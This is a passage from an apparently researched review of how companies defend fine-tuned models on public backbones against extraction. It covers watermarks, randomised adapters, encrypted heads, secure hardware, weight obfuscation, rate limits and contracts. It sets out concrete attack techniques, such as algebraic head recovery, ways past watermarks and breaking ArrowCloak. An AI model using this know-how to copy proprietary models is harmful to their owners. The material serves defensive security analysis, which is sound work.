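After three training passes, the MNLI copy repeated about 207 planted answers, compared with the 11 expected from a copy without the watermark. This is strong evidence of copying. The SQuAD copy repeated only about five after the same amount of training. The watermark did not make either copy much worse.

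Krishna and colleagues suggest that an attacker can respond by training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example, or by returning random answers to the exact queries used in the extraction. The attacker can also train a second copy on the first copy's answers to new queries. This is cheap when the backbone is public, because the attacker can download it again and query the first copy for free. If the attacker never offers the copy to others, the company cannot test it.

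Planted wrong answers are also weak evidence when the attacker sends few queries. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker receives one or two planted answers in 1,536 queries and about ten in 10,000. Ten might be enough for a 200-class model, where an unrelated model would rarely make the same mistakes, but one or two prove nothing about a two-class model. To plant 100 in 1,536 queries, the defender would have to answer about one query in 15 wrongly. An attacker who solves for a frozen head with more answers than unknowns can also usually spot a planted answer, because it doesn't fit the other equations.

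Even a rate of 0.1% is unacceptable for some products, and Atli and colleagues mention malware detection as an example. A company also has to prove theft with evidence from something it added, because anyone may download the public backbone and a suspect's use of it doesn't show theft.

### Answering with more than one model

Wang and colleagues suggest training two LoRA adapters on the same backbone and choosing one at random for each query. The company trains adapters A and B together to minimise

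L(A) + L(B) − λ KL(A‖B).

L is each adapter's ordinary task loss, KL measures how much the two adapters' output probabilities differ, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. Both adapters should classify birds correctly but otherwise disagree as much as possible.

The table shows how much accuracy copies of the bird classifier lost to this defence, with 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Same backbone: accuracy without defence | Points lost | Different backbone: accuracy without defence | Points lost |
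|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 70.9% | 50.1 | 6.8% | 5.6 |
| StolenLoRA, random choice | 75.4% | 23.0 | 45.7% | 15.6 |
| StolenLoRA, selective | 73.2% | 9.6 | 50.1% | 14.3 |

With the victim's backbone, the Knockoff Nets copy fell to 20.8%, but the selective StolenLoRA copy still reached about 64%. A copy trained on answers from both adapters moves towards their average. For a picture of a gull, both adapters favour "gull", so their average does too. For a photograph of a street, one adapter may favour "gull" and the other "sparrow", and the average hides how either adapter uses the features. The selective attack also takes many of its labels from the class names used to generate the pictures, not from the API, so the defence can't corrupt them.

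An attacker who sends the same picture five times has a 94% chance of seeing both adapters' answers, and averaging the answers removes most of the randomness. The company could respond by always using the same adapter for the same picture. Wang and colleagues did not test the repeated queries or this response to them.

*MISLEADER* (Cheng, 2025) combines several networks of different designs, all distilled from the original model. They are trained to predict accurately on ordinary inputs while reducing what a simulated copy can learn from their predictions. The method does not assume that attack queries look unusual, and Cheng reports that it made extraction harder while preserving the service's usefulness. But Shafran and colleagues' experiments showed that correct answers to ordinary inputs are also good training labels, so this kind of defence can withhold little from an attacker who has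 realistic inputs.

### Hiding or replacing the backbone

A company can keep the name of its backbone secret at no cost, but an attacker can often work it out from the API's answers. An attacker who can't identify the backbone can use a different one, which reduces accuracy only slightly for text. Secrecy helps more when the target is an image classifier and the attacker has only pictures unrelated to its task.

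A company can also avoid public weights. Atli and colleagues' copies recovered much less of a victim's accuracy when the victim was trained from random weights. But those victims, which were also smaller networks, were less accurate than the pretrained ones, by 6.6 points on traffic signs and 10.1 on CIFAR-10.

Pretraining a private backbone on public data should avoid most of that loss, and takes only days for a model like BERT-base. The attacker could no longer calculate the victim's features, so they could not solve for a frozen head and would find it harder to design adversarial examples on the public network. A private backbone might do little against ordinary extraction, because a public backbone of similar quality would still give the attacker a good starting point.

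Moving the fine-tuned model further from the public weights prevents the attacker from solving for the head exactly, but is little defence against ordinary extraction, because a copy only has to match the victim's answers. Extraction becomes harder when fine-tuning adds a skill that the backbone lacks and the attacker's queries don't exercise, as on MNLI, but a company can't create that condition by raising the learning rate.

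### Letting customers run the backbone

Some services ask customers to run the public backbone themselves. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for confidential inputs such as chest X-rays. The customer's computer turns the picture into features and encrypts them. The company's server applies its private head without decrypting them and returns scores that only the customer can read. Encrypting just the head takes 0.4 to 2.2 seconds per picture, whereas earlier systems that protected a whole ResNet-50 took minutes.

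When the backbone is public, an attacker knows the features and can solve for a linear head from precise scores. A ResNet-50 ends in 2,048 features, so 2,049 queries would be enough. Gecko makes this harder by collecting features from 52 places in the network and compressing each group to 2,000 numbers, for a total of 104,000.

Wei and colleagues used up to 6,400 ImageNet photographs to attack classifiers that recognise 101 kinds of object. An attacker who fine-tuned the victim's backbone reached 93.1% accuracy against an ordinary classifier that scored 94.5%. The same attack reached 85.7% against Gecko, which scored 95.5%. Freezing the backbone and training a head on Gecko's exact features gave only 55.8%. Wei and colleagues call the 85.7% a substantial risk, and claim only that publishing the backbone did not add to that risk in these tests.

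But the attacker who used the exact features had far too little information, because 6,400 queries supply just 6% of the equations needed for 104,000 features. About 104,000 varied queries should be enough to recover the head, apart from small errors introduced by the encryption. At 2.2 seconds each, they would take less than three days. Gecko's extra features mean the algebraic attack needs about fifty times as many queries, but they don't rule it out.

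### Models on the customer's own device

If a model runs on a customer's phone or computer, the customer can read its weights from memory. *Secure hardware*, or a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of the processor that hides code and data from the device's owner. Running a whole network there can be about 50 times slower than on a graphics processor, so many designs protect only part of the network.

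Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) attacked five such designs in *No Privacy Left Outside*. The attacker downloads the public model, replaces the corresponding weights with all those the device exposes, and fine-tunes the result on a small number of hard labels from the victim. The number of queries was less than 1% of the number of training examples. The table gives the copy's accuracy relative to that of a copy made by attacking a fully protected model, averaged over three network designs and four datasets. It also gives one example.

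| What the secure hardware protects | Relative accuracy of the copy | Example: ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 15.4% |
| The last layer | 3.92 | 70.1% |
| The first four layers | 4.03 | 78.0% |
| The largest 1% of weights | 3.91 | 74.8% |
| A random fifth of the layers | 3.76 | 79.3% |
| Non-linear layers, with the other weights scrambled | 4.28 | 78.5% |
| Private additions to a public backbone (TEESlice) | 1.23 | 10.9% |
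| Nothing | 4.28 | 81.6% |

Partial protection fails because the public model provides good substitutes for the missing weights, as Al Rafi and colleagues found when they restored two layers of a fine-tuned BERT. Fine-tuning spreads what the model learns from private data across the whole network, so the exposed layers contain much of it, and an attacker needs only a few labels to fit the substitutes to those layers. Four of the designs had to run an average of 82% to 95% of the computation in secure hardware to limit the attacker as much as full protection would.

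Zhang and colleagues' alternative, TEESlice, separates private weights from public ones before training. The public backbone stays unchanged and runs on the graphics processor, except for its non-linear steps, which run in secure hardware. The company trains small extra pieces that connect nearby layers of the backbone, then repeatedly removes the least important ones as long as accuracy stays within 1% of its target. These pieces contain all the weights trained on private data and also run in secure hardware.

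The secure hardware also has to hide the features it sends to the graphics processor. It adds a random mask r to the features h, and later removes the mask's effect:

g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h).

This works because each layer on the graphics processor is linear. TEESlice put only about 5% of the computation in secure hardware and processed 6 to 47 times as many images per second as a fully protected model. Accuracy usually changed little, though ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 76.8% on CIFAR-100.

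TEESlice limits the attacker to ordinary extraction through queries but does not prevent it. The 15.4% in the table is so low partly because the attacker had fewer than five labels per class. When Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 30,000 queries, copies of TEESlice models did about as well as copies of fully protected ones. Leaving the public backbone unchanged is an advantage for a model on a device, because exposing the backbone reveals nothing private, but it makes a simple head easier to recover when the model is behind an API.

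### Scrambled weights

Another way to use a fast graphics processor is to give it disguised weights. Early methods rescaled and reordered the columns of each weight matrix and kept the key in secure hardware. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers used the public model to defeat these methods. Neither rescaling nor reordering changes a column's direction, and fine-tuning changes it only slightly, so each disguised column still points almost the same way as its public counterpart.

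A defence called ArrowCloak therefore also changed the directions. It replaced each column wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers and v is a secret vector shared by all the columns, and then shuffled the columns. Its designers argued that undoing this was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. It rewrote the recovery of ArrowCloak's weights in the form of that problem, but a proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

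They also broke the method in practice. Because every column contains some multiple of the same v, the attacker can find v's direction by analysing all the columns together. The attacker then removes the part of each column along v, which leaves 767 of 768 dimensions in a BERT-base matrix, and matches what remains to the public columns. The attack needed no queries and matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. The recovered classifiers agreed with the victim models on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. Using 512 secret directions instead of one reduced agreement on SST-2 to 48%, about the level of guessing, but also greatly increased the secure hardware's workload.

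*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in five obfuscation methods, including ArrowCloak. The attacker had the public model, several differently disguised versions of the same weights, and labels for up to 1% of the task data. The attacker's copies averaged 90.3% to 90.6% accuracy across ten combinations of model and task, depending on the method. An attacker with the undisguised weights reached 91.1%, and one who only fine-tuned the public model on the same labels reached 62.5%.

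Zhou and colleagues then designed a disguise that mixes both rows and columns, which lowered their attack's average to 62.2%. They did not adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they say they do not claim universal security. When ArrowCloak appeared, it had also stopped the best attack then known.

### Rate limits and contracts

Rate limits help least when a shared backbone has reduced the number of queries that extraction needs. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account could collect the 769 answers for a frozen two-class BERT head in a day and the 10,000 used by StolenLoRA in ten days. The full MNLI attack, with 392,702 queries, would take more than a year. An attacker can shorten these times by opening more accounts, as the companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude allegedly did.

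Atli and colleagues consider charging every customer in advance for more than 100,000 queries, which would make extra accounts expensive. Both this and strict identity checks would drive away small customers. They conclude that such measures slow extraction but do not prevent it. Rate limits are still useful alongside other defences. If hard labels or a second adapter force the attacker to send ten times as many queries, an attack that would have taken ten days under a rate limit takes a hundred.

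A contract can forbid customers from training a model on the answers they receive. The ban doesn't reduce what the answers reveal, but it gives the company grounds to close an account or sue, especially if a watermark provides evidence. It has little effect on someone who uses a false name and keeps the copy private. It matters more for a large, identifiable customer, such as the shop that has already paid for labels on 100,000 of its own reviews. No detector can distinguish the shop's queries from legitimate use, because they were legitimate when the shop sent them, but the shop risks losing money and damaging its reputation if it breaks the contract.
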